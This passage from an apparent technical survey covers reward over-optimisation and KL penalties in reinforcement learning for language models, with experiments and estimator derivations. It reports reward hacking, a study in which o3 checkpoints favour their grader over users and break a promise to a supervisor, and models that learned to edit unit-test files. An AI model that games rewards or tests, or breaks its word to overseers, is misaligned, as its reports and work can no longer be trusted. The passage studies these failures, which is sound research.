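The evidence is a single chart in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the team's report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Over about 700 steps of training against the helpfulness reward model, the reward trended upwards while the model's pass rate on programming problems from the contest site CodeForces fell. The chart's pass-rate axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about eight percentage points.

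The DeepSeek team calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases in the reward model. The chart supports this less directly than Gao and colleagues' curves support their claim, because CodeForces measures programming and the reward measures helpfulness. The two lines are therefore not proxy and gold measures of the same quantity. A policy could become more helpful and still lose some programming skill because training was pushing it towards other things. Human helpfulness ratings from the same run would separate the two explanations, but the chart doesn't include any.

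The helpfulness reward model was trained only on questions that did not call for reasoning. The team had it score only the final answer, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when an answer scores well, the update also makes the trace before it more likely, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The helpfulness reward could plausibly have damaged reasoning in this way, though the team did not test this.

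To prevent this, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that over the whole stage, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and its CodeForces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. The released model therefore shows no sign of the trade-off in the chart. However, the stage also rewarded correct code, which could have hidden a loss caused by the preference reward.

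The gain in helpfulness may also be smaller than it looks. The score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. But DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy was trained towards judgements much like those used to score it on the benchmark.

### A small KL divergence and a large loss

A much smaller experiment shows that a policy can go wrong quickly and that there may be little sign of this in the measured KL. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with its reasoning mode switched off.

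Sahoo and Shenk's proxy reward counts the legal citations, legal jargon and words in a response. It converts each count to standard deviations above or below the reference model's average, capped at 3, and weights citations at 1.0, jargon at 0.7 and length at 0.3. Correctness adds nothing to the reward. Because this is a hand-written exaggeration of a judge that favours lawyerly prose, it shows what optimisation does to a bad proxy but not how bad learned reward models are. They optimised it with GRPO for 476 steps, with eight responses per question, β = 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

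On 320 test questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after. The model was instructed to end with a line giving its answer, and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 11%, which accounts for the entire loss in accuracy. Of the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training. These are too few answers to show that the model kept its legal ability, and on a separate set of 84 questions the trained model gave only five answers, one of them right.

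The length reward is part of the cause. It keeps increasing until a response reaches about 308 words, which is more than fits in the 256-token limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and because the answer comes last, the limit cuts it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the collapse is truncation and how much is a learned habit of not answering. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. Either way, the policy is exploiting the proxy, which rewards the extra words that push the answer past the limit.

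They also tested three early checkpoints on the set of 84 questions:

| Training step | Logged KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

Accuracy fell by a third, from 42 correct answers to 28, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. The size of the fall is uncertain because it amounts to 14 questions. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 31 percentage points for the fall. That interval doesn't include variation between training runs, since there was only one run.

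The logged KL figures could be totals over whole responses or averages per token, and the two readings imply very different amounts of change. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2). If 0.0073 nats were the divergence over whole responses, accuracy could differ from the reference model's by at most 6 points at step 45, and by at most 2 points at step 15. Accuracy could then fall by no more than about 8 points between those steps, half of what Sahoo and Shenk measured. Chance could explain the gap, and so could a difference between the training prompts, where the software logged the divergence, and the test questions. But training software also commonly logs KL divergence as an average per token. In that case, a 136-token response at step 45 has a total divergence of about 1 nat, which is a substantial move from the reference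 model.

The final collapse shows how misleading a per-token figure can be. Lowering the share of answered questions from 90% to 11% requires a divergence of at least

0.11 · log(0.11/0.90) + 0.89 · log(0.89/0.10) = 1.7 nats per response

That is about 0.007 nats per token over 250 tokens. A policy can therefore stop answering almost entirely while its average KL per token stays below 0.01, so a small average is reassuring only if one knows what it was taken over.

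Sahoo and Shenk also built a separate score to flag responses that merely look lawyerly. Length dominated that score too, so it rose to its ceiling along with the reward and became uninformative. A measure can only reveal over-optimisation if it doesn't share the proxy reward's weaknesses.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict instead of just outputting a number. Some write a reasoning trace first, which lets them check details before they decide and might make them harder to exploit.

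Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on short stories, using Qwen3 models throughout. They first built a gold judge by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to label about 21,800 story pairs, on which they trained proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

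They trained two kinds of proxy judge at each size. Answer-only judges, trained with supervised fine-tuning, give a verdict immediately. Thinking judges write a reasoning trace first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's verdict. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

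The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO. The policies ran with their own reasoning mode off. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the proxy judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts did not cancel out, the pair went into the DPO loss, with β = 0.02. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, and the gold judge compared snapshots of the policies along the way.

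Those comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning about 85%.

Policies trained with the more accurate judges usually turned out worse. For each judge size, the table shows how far ahead the policy trained with the answer-only judge finished, according to the gold judge, compared with the one trained with the thinking judge. The first gap compares each run's best snapshot, and the second compares the average of its best five.

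| Policy size | Judge size | Gap at the peak, in Elo (95% interval) | Gap over the best five snapshots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
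| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead at the peak was 126 points across all eight. The interval excludes zero in five settings. The intervals cover noise in the gold judge's comparisons but not variation between training runs, and each setting had one run per judge.

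One run with a thinking judge shows over-optimisation clearly. The judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, so the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only the changes are comparable. Across the eight settings, policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

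Larger policies also peaked sooner under the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

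A judge's accuracy is measured on stories that people wrote, but training relies on its verdicts about the policy's own stories, which change as the policy learns. A more accurate judge can therefore train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GRPO may produce reasoning traces that lead to the right verdict on familiar stories but not on unfamiliar ones, because it rewards only the verdict. They did find that a judge can become too specialised to train a policy well. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps of GRPO trained a better policy than the same judge after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

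Larger judges generally helped, as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with the 4-billion answer-only judge, 1,549 with the 8-billion one and 1,719 with the 14-billion one. The benefit levelled off among thinking judges, with a peak of 1,507 at 8 billion parameters and 1,451 at 14 billion.

### What the sweep over β found

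Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with an answer-only judge at five values of β, and the weakest penalty gave the best result. In the part of the data that includes KL measurements, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01.

The penalty may still be useful, because the ratings in this sweep stop at step 260, and a strong penalty in a short run mainly stops the policy from learning what it still can from the judge. At its peak, the policy with β = 0.1 had a KL divergence of 0.06 on the study's smoothed scale, compared with 0.89 for β = 0.002. In the worked example with three responses, true reward also rises at first as β falls from a high value, then declines. A longer sweep would be needed to find where the decline starts here.

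### How much the reversal proves

Raychev and colleagues are cautious about what caused the reversal, because the thinking judges differ from the answer-only ones in their training method as well as in writing a trace. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It covers only creative writing, and it doesn't show how a reasoning policy would respond to either kind of judge, because the policies wrote no traces.

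The larger concern is that the gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only proxies that it doesn't share with the thinking ones. The researchers had a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best snapshots. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). This is consistent with no difference, but the sample is small and this judge is also a Qwen3 model.

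The stories give another reason for doubt. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that the same opening appears under nearly every other prompt. The high gold rating may therefore reflect a weakness shared by the gold judge and the proxy. If so, the answer-only runs also over-optimised, and the gold judge failed to detect it.

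*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned increasing reward from those judges while their gold scores began to fall, whereas those trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores on both training and test prompts. This study also uses a model as its gold judge, so its high gold scores have the same two possible meanings. Together, the studies give no general reason to prefer either kind of judge, but they suggest choosing a judge by evaluating the policies it trains, and checking those policies with something other than a closely related model.

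### Whether a model follows its grader

A gold curve falls only after a policy has found and exploited an error in its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call reward-seeking, which can appear earlier. A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever automated process scores the model's outputs.

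Ordinary testing can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the developers if the grader rewards what the developers want, because both behave identically. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

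Suppose the style is the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python. If the first copy, which believes that the grader likes comprehensions, uses them 80% of the time and the second copy uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents give the grader and the users opposing preferences because, when early versions described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

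The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than early ones, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

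A second test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that was hard to finish without it. When the documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When they indicated that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it keep its promise when they indicated that the grader rewards honesty.

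These results concern what a model's behaviour depends on, whereas a gold curve measures how good the behaviour is. A policy could become more reward-seeking while its gold score is still rising, as long as the grader is right, but it would then do what the grader rewards even where the grader is wrong. A policy could also over-optimise without seeking reward. The legal model learned to write long, jargon-filled responses, and it could have done so without representing a grader at all, because GRPO makes high-scoring responses more likely regardless of why the policy wrote them.

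The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify it. This worked in nearly every case, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The method is therefore better suited to comparing checkpoints than to giving one model an absolute score.

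### How far checkable rewards avoid the problem

The usual reply is that reasoning models learn mostly from checkable mathematics and code. A lecture in the online RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lists this among the reasons reinforcement learning now works, arguing that unambiguous rewards avoid the reward hacking seen in RLHF.

Experience largely supports this for problems with a single final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rewards computed by a program, 26 times as long as DeepSeek-R1's preference phase, and its competition mathematics score rose to about five times its starting value. Optimising such a reward for longer mostly leads the model to solve more problems, because the proxy and the goal are nearly the same.

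The protection comes from that match between reward and goal, and computing the reward with a program does not guarantee it. The legal proxy was also a program, and it counted citations and words without error, but the policy still learned to stop answering. The questions had known answers that the reward could have used. In his book on training with program-computed rewards, Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

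Coding tasks offer a more practical loophole when the model can access the tests. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The training also seems to have taught them something more general than editing tests. In an experiment on short Python tasks, where the documents concerned coding style and never mentioned editing tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Developers can close such a loophole by denying the model access to the tests, which is easier than correcting a learned judge's biases.

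Helpfulness and open-ended writing have no equivalent check. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge directly on readers' votes, but its choices still differed from readers' votes on about a fifth of new pairs, and no one can compute which choice is right. DeepSeek-R1 still needed a limit on preference training after extensive training on checkable tasks. For tasks without a reliable reward, the DeepSeek team relied largely on human-annotated supervised examples, and it describes scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

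## How the KL term is computed inside an update

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every response the policy could write, so no training program can calculate it exactly. Developers estimate it from the responses already sampled for training. The formula they use and where they put it in the update vary. Some combinations restrain the policy in unintended ways, and one doesn't restrain it at all.

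### Estimating the value from samples

For a response that the policy has written, let r be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. John Schulman, who co-developed PPO, set out three estimators in a blog post that became popular with practitioners:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the response, r is 0.5 and the estimators give 0.693, 0.240 and 0.193. If it is half as likely, r is 2 and they give −0.693, 0.240 and 0.307. The estimate of the KL divergence is the average of one estimator's values over many sampled responses.

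k1 comes straight from the definition, so its average is correct, but single values are noisy and can be negative. k3 adds the term r − 1, whose average under the policy is zero, because multiplying each response's probability by r gives its reference probability, and those sum to one. The extra term therefore leaves the average unchanged while cancelling much of the noise. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The true divergence is 0.005. A single sample gives a k1 of either 0.095 or −0.105, but a k3 of either 0.0044 or 0.0058.

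This advantage fades as the policy moves away. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, k3 is about as noisy as k1. Both still average to the true value of 0.37, whereas k2 averages 0.29. k2 is biased and is accurate only when the two models are close.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses and is largest for those the reference model almost never produces. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy has almost stopped producing something the reference model often produces.

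Suppose again that the reference model gives A and B 0.5 each, and the policy now writes A 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats and would hardly rise if the policy stopped writing B altogether. The forward KL is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the policy's probability of B approaches zero. If instead the policy writes B half the time and the reference model writes it 0.1% of the time, the reverse KL is 2.8 nats and the forward KL is 0.69. Reverse KL therefore mainly discourages new behaviour, while forward KL mainly discourages losing old behaviour. Since reward models tend to fail on unfamiliar responses, reverse KL is the more natural choice for preventing over-optimisation.

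### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence more than its value. When the policy's parameters change, the average of an estimator k changes for two reasons: the policy samples different responses, and k takes a different value on each response. The full gradient has a term for each:

gradient of the average of k = average of ( k · ∇ log π(y | x) ) + average of ( ∇k )

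Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. When PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, it treats the penalty as a fixed number, like any reward, so the update contains only the first term. When GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step, so the update contains only the second term.

Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for the loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. With k1, the second term is the average of ∇ log π, which is always zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the policy. With k3, the second term is the gradient of the forward KL. With k2, it is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL, even though k2 is the only one of the three that gives a biased estimate of the KL's value. (The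 paper uses the names forward and reverse the other way round.)

The two-response example shows how large the differences can be. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives A 0.9. The table shows the slope of the penalty with respect to A's probability. The correct slope is 2.20, and a positive slope pushes that probability back towards 0.5.

| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.37) | Slope if subtracted from the reward | Slope if added to the loss |
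|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.29 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.37 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

A negative slope means that the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. Subtracting k3 from the reward gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL, so the update lowers B's probability further. Close to the reference model, the k3 loss gives almost the correct slope. With A's probability at 0.55, it gives 0.202, and the correct value is 0.201.

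Further away, the k3 loss steers training towards a different policy. Under a forward KL penalty, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( m − reward(y) )

where m is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier example of a bland response A, a good response B and a confident wrong response C that the reward model overrates. At β = 0.2, the reverse penalty leads to probabilities of 1%, 52% and 47%, and the forward penalty to 10%, 26% and 64%. The forward penalty preserves more of A, which the reference model favoured, but C takes most of the rest, and expected true reward is −0.38 instead of 0.05. The same β doesn't mean the same strength in the two cases, so this isn't a fair contest between them. But a developer who sets β with one formula in mind and runs the other will get a different policy.

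The divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and software usually computes a loss at each token and adds them up. Tang and Munos point out that this omits each token's effect on everything after it. If, early in a long response, a policy starts a line of reasoning that the reference model would never produce, a token-level loss penalises the opening words only for their own improbability, and not for the improbable text they lead to. The full gradient includes this effect by weighting each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end.

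### What the experiments found

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer and β = 0.001. The k3 loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL, as one would expect close to the reference model. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which was far from it at the start, by minimising the KL divergence alone. The k3 loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, and also accounting for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. Tang and Munos suspect that long reasoning runs are more like the second case, but they didn't test any.

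*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared k1 and k3, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with checkable rewards and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Subtracting k3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tried, from 0.05 to 1. Adding k1 to the loss made some runs unstable, probably because of the noise. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over k3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

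These results favour the correct gradient but not stronger regularisation, since a lower β gave higher scores in both stable combinations.

### Correcting the KL term in GRPO

GRPO's KL term has another fault when the data come from an older policy. Developers often take several updates on one batch of responses, or generate responses on separate machines that lag behind, so the policy that produced a response (π_old) differs slightly from the one being trained (π). The KL term is then averaged over the old policy's responses when it should be averaged over the current policy's. The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance weight, w = π / π_old. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.4, that token's term is doubled.

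GRPO applies this weight to the reward part of its objective but not to the KL part, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, observed. Their corrected term is w · k3. The correction matters even on fresh data, where w equals 1, because w still has a gradient. Differentiating the product gives

∇( w · k3 ) = w · ( k3 + 1 − r ) · ∇ log π = w · log( π / π_ref ) · ∇ log π

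That is the correct gradient of the reverse KL at that token. The weight therefore also corrects the direction of the k3 loss's gradient, provided the software differentiates w. The gradient still omits the effect on later tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also explain where k3 comes from. A KL divergence between quantities that need not sum to one includes a correction for the difference in their totals:

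unnormalised KL = Σ π · log( π / π_ref ) + Σ ( π_ref − π )

Averaging k3 over the policy's responses gives this expression. The second sum is zero for two proper probability distributions, so the average of k3 equals the KL divergence.

The algorithm that they built on this analysis, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), derives a loss for each direction of KL with the importance weights in place. Its reference model is the old policy itself. In the reverse version, a response with reward R contributes

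w · ( R − β · log w ) · ∇ log π

to the update, so the reward falls as the response becomes more likely than it was under the old policy. A variant called RPG-REINFORCE produces the same gradient by treating the whole weight as a fixed number.

Large weights make these updates noisy, so RPG clips the weights, to between 0.8 and 1.28 in the main experiments. It clips the weight on the reward and the KL term together. PPO's ordinary clipping does not limit the weight on a response that has a negative advantage and has become much more probable, but RPG caps that weight too. Clipping means that the algorithm no longer follows the exact gradient, which Zhang and colleagues accept in exchange for stability.

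RPG replaces its reference model with the current policy after a set number of updates, or once the average KL per token passes a threshold. This works as a trust region, limiting how far the policy moves between replacements but not how far it moves from its starting point. The program can also store the old policy's probabilities in advance, so it doesn't have to keep a second model in memory.

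Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on about 13,900 mathematics problems with checkable answers, using β = 0.0001. They compared RPG with GRPO and with DAPO, which builds on GRPO but drops the KL term. The table gives final accuracy with an 8,000-token context, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% | 91.1% |
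| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% | 93.8% |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.4% | 47.0% | 94.9% |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.1% | 48.3% | 94.5% |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.1% | 50.7% | 94.0% |

RPG did less well in other settings. With a 4,000-token context, DAPO finished at 51.6% on OlympiadBench, ahead of every version of RPG (46.7% to 50.7%). With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the RPG versions finished between 8.8% and 12.3% on AIME 2024, some above and some below GRPO's 10.9%, and all above DAPO's 7.6%.

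The correction to the KL term is mathematically sound, but the benchmarks comparing RPG with GRPO are weak evidence of how much it helps. RPG also adopts DAPO's wider clip range, its filter for prompts that are too easy or too hard, and its penalty for overlong answers, so the gap between the two methods doesn't measure the effect of the correction alone. The KL term was also tiny, since at β = 0.0001 doubling a response's probability adds a penalty of 0.00007, against a reward on the order of 1. Raising β to 0.001 in one version lowered accuracy.

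### Learning token values instead

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) presents KLQ, a method in which the model learns the value of each possible next token. The definition of that value includes the KL penalty, so KLQ doesn't need a separate KL term.

Let Q(s, a) be the reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to the text so far, s, minus the KL penalties still to come. The optimal next-token distribution has the same form as the optimal policy over whole responses:

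π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

V(s) is the value of the text so far, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for Q gives

Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

DPO rearranges the same kind of formula to compute a reward from a language model. KLQ computes Q from the policy, the reference model and a small added network for V, so it needs no separate network for Q. At β = 0.1, if the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the token's Q-value is 0.07 higher than V(s).

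KLQ samples responses from the current policy and fits Q to a target by squared error. Because Q contains the policy, this regression is also what updates the policy. The target starts from the prediction error at each token:

δ = reward received + V(text after the token) − Q(token)

target = Q(token) + δ + λ · δ(next token) + λ² · δ(token after that) + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far beyond the current token the target extends. The reward model scores only finished responses, so with λ near 0 the score would reach earlier tokens very slowly. At λ = 1 most of the terms cancel, and the target becomes the final reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios of all later tokens. For example, if the reward is 1, β is 0.1 and the later log-ratios sum to 3, the target is 0.7. If Q is currently 0.6, the regression raises the token's probability, V or both. The target for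 an earlier token thus includes the KL penalty for the text that follows it, which token-level losses leave out.

Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a second KL penalty, towards the previous policy. The proof assumes that each regression is solved exactly and that each target moves a fraction α of the way from the current Q to the full target. The second penalty has strength β · (1 − α)/α, so the two penalties are equally strong at α = 0.5, and the second vanishes at α = 1, the value used in the experiments.

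The tests of KLQ used Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and learned reward models. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards and similar trade-offs between reward and KL, although the settings had been tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every β tested, but it judged only 32 prompts per dataset. Neither task involves reasoning traces, and similar reward at similar KL gives no reason to expect KLQ to over-optimise less than PPO.

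### When the KL term makes training less stable

Developers often add a KL penalty for stability, but the penalty can itself produce very large gradients. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) point to the gradient of the reverse KL at a token:

∇ log π · ( log( π / π_ref ) + 1 )

The logarithm grows without bound, but slowly, as the reference probability approaches zero while the policy's doesn't. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 5.6 when the reference probability is 0.001 and 19 when it is one in a billion.

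In GRPO's k3 loss, the factor is instead 1 − r, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This factor stays below 1 when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, but it can become very large and negative when the policy gives it a lower one. If the policy's probability is a thousandth of the reference model's, the factor is −999, compared with about −6 for the exact formula. The policy seldom samples such tokens, but a batch of long reasoning traces contains millions of tokens, and a few of the rare ones can dominate an update.

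Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with a reward for accuracy, using a learning rate five times the standard one and a batch twelve times smaller. With GRPO, the model learned quickly at first, but its accuracy then collapsed to below its level before training. Of the KL penalties they tried, only β = 1.0 helped prevent the collapse, and it reduced accuracy. The gradient's size also spiked in the runs with a penalty. Most training software caps the gradient's size but leaves its direction unchanged, so a spike can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

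GRPO collapsed at these settings even without a KL term, so the term didn't cause the collapse. The experiment shows that an ordinary KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse when the settings are too aggressive, and that it causes gradient spikes. If the software used GRPO's k3 loss, those spikes came from tokens whose probability under the policy had fallen close to zero, which the exact formula doesn't describe.

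Shah and colleagues found that the penalty did help when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with responses from policies that were 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date. Large training runs often use such stale responses to avoid waiting for new ones. Training was unstable without a KL term, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it with β = 0.005. A modest penalty can therefore control the drift that stale data cause, even if it can't make up for a learning rate that is too high.

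### Whether to keep the term

DAPO removed the KL term in 2025 for training on checkable rewards. It argued that a model learning to write long reasoning traces has to move far from its starting point, so penalising distance works against the purpose of the training. Dropping the term also saves the memory used by a fixed reference model. Shah and colleagues' results on fresh data support the choice, since scores rose as β fell.

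DeepSeek kept the KL term but made it weak. When it applied the R1-Zero recipe to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. In a k3 loss, if the policy has made a token more likely than it was under the reference model, this β limits the pull back to at most 0.001, however large the increase, whereas a correct response in the earlier GRPO example has an advantage of 1.73. The penalty can therefore do little to hold back new behaviour, and it mainly stops the policy from dropping tokens to which the recent reference model gave high probability.

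Both choices depend on the reward being reliable. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure or limits the effect of flaws in the reward. A weak penalty towards a regularly replaced reference model guards against a single stretch of training going wrong, but not against the reward becoming unreliable far from the starting model. Trusting the reward is usually reasonable when it comes from a program that checks final answers.

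Periodically replacing the reference model assumes that the reward stays reliable as the model moves away from its starting point. That assumption is much less reasonable when the reward comes from a learned judge, as DeepSeek's run against a helpfulness reward model suggests. A fixed reference model with a larger β suits a reward that is reliable only near the starting point, but it also limits real improvement, which may be why periodic replacement did better in the summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. Some developers penalise distance from both the starting model and the latest reference model. Replacement alone does not limit the total distance, so a developer has to decide by other means when to stop.

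## Staying close to both the starting model and the latest one

Penalising distance from the starting model limits reward hacking, while penalising distance from the latest policy keeps each update reliable. The gradient is computed from responses that the latest policy wrote, so it becomes unreliable once the policy has changed much. Neither penalty replaces the other, because thousands of small, reliable updates can still take a policy far from the starting model, and a single oversized update can damage a policy that was still close to it.

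PPO uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model (π₀) and, separately, clipping to keep each update close to the latest policy (π_t). He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these limits increasingly conflict. Suppose the penalty in effect keeps the probability of some response between 20% and 80%, and clipping lets one update change it by at most 10 percentage points. If the latest policy gives the response a probability of 50%, the next policy can give it anything from 40% to 60%. If the latest probability is 78%, the next must be between 68% and 80%. A move to 85% would be small enough to be reliable, but the penalty rules it out, and most of the range that both limits allow is back towards the starting model. If the best policy behaves very differently from the starting model, that range may never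 include it.

This picture is too stark in one respect, because a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model but doesn't prevent it. A large enough reward outweighs the penalty, and a developer can always lower β. Clipping affects how many steps it takes to reach the policy that maximises the penalised reward, but not which policy that is. Still, PPO has no single setting that trades closeness to the starting model against closeness to the latest one.

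### One reference model in place of two

He and colleagues put both distances into one objective:

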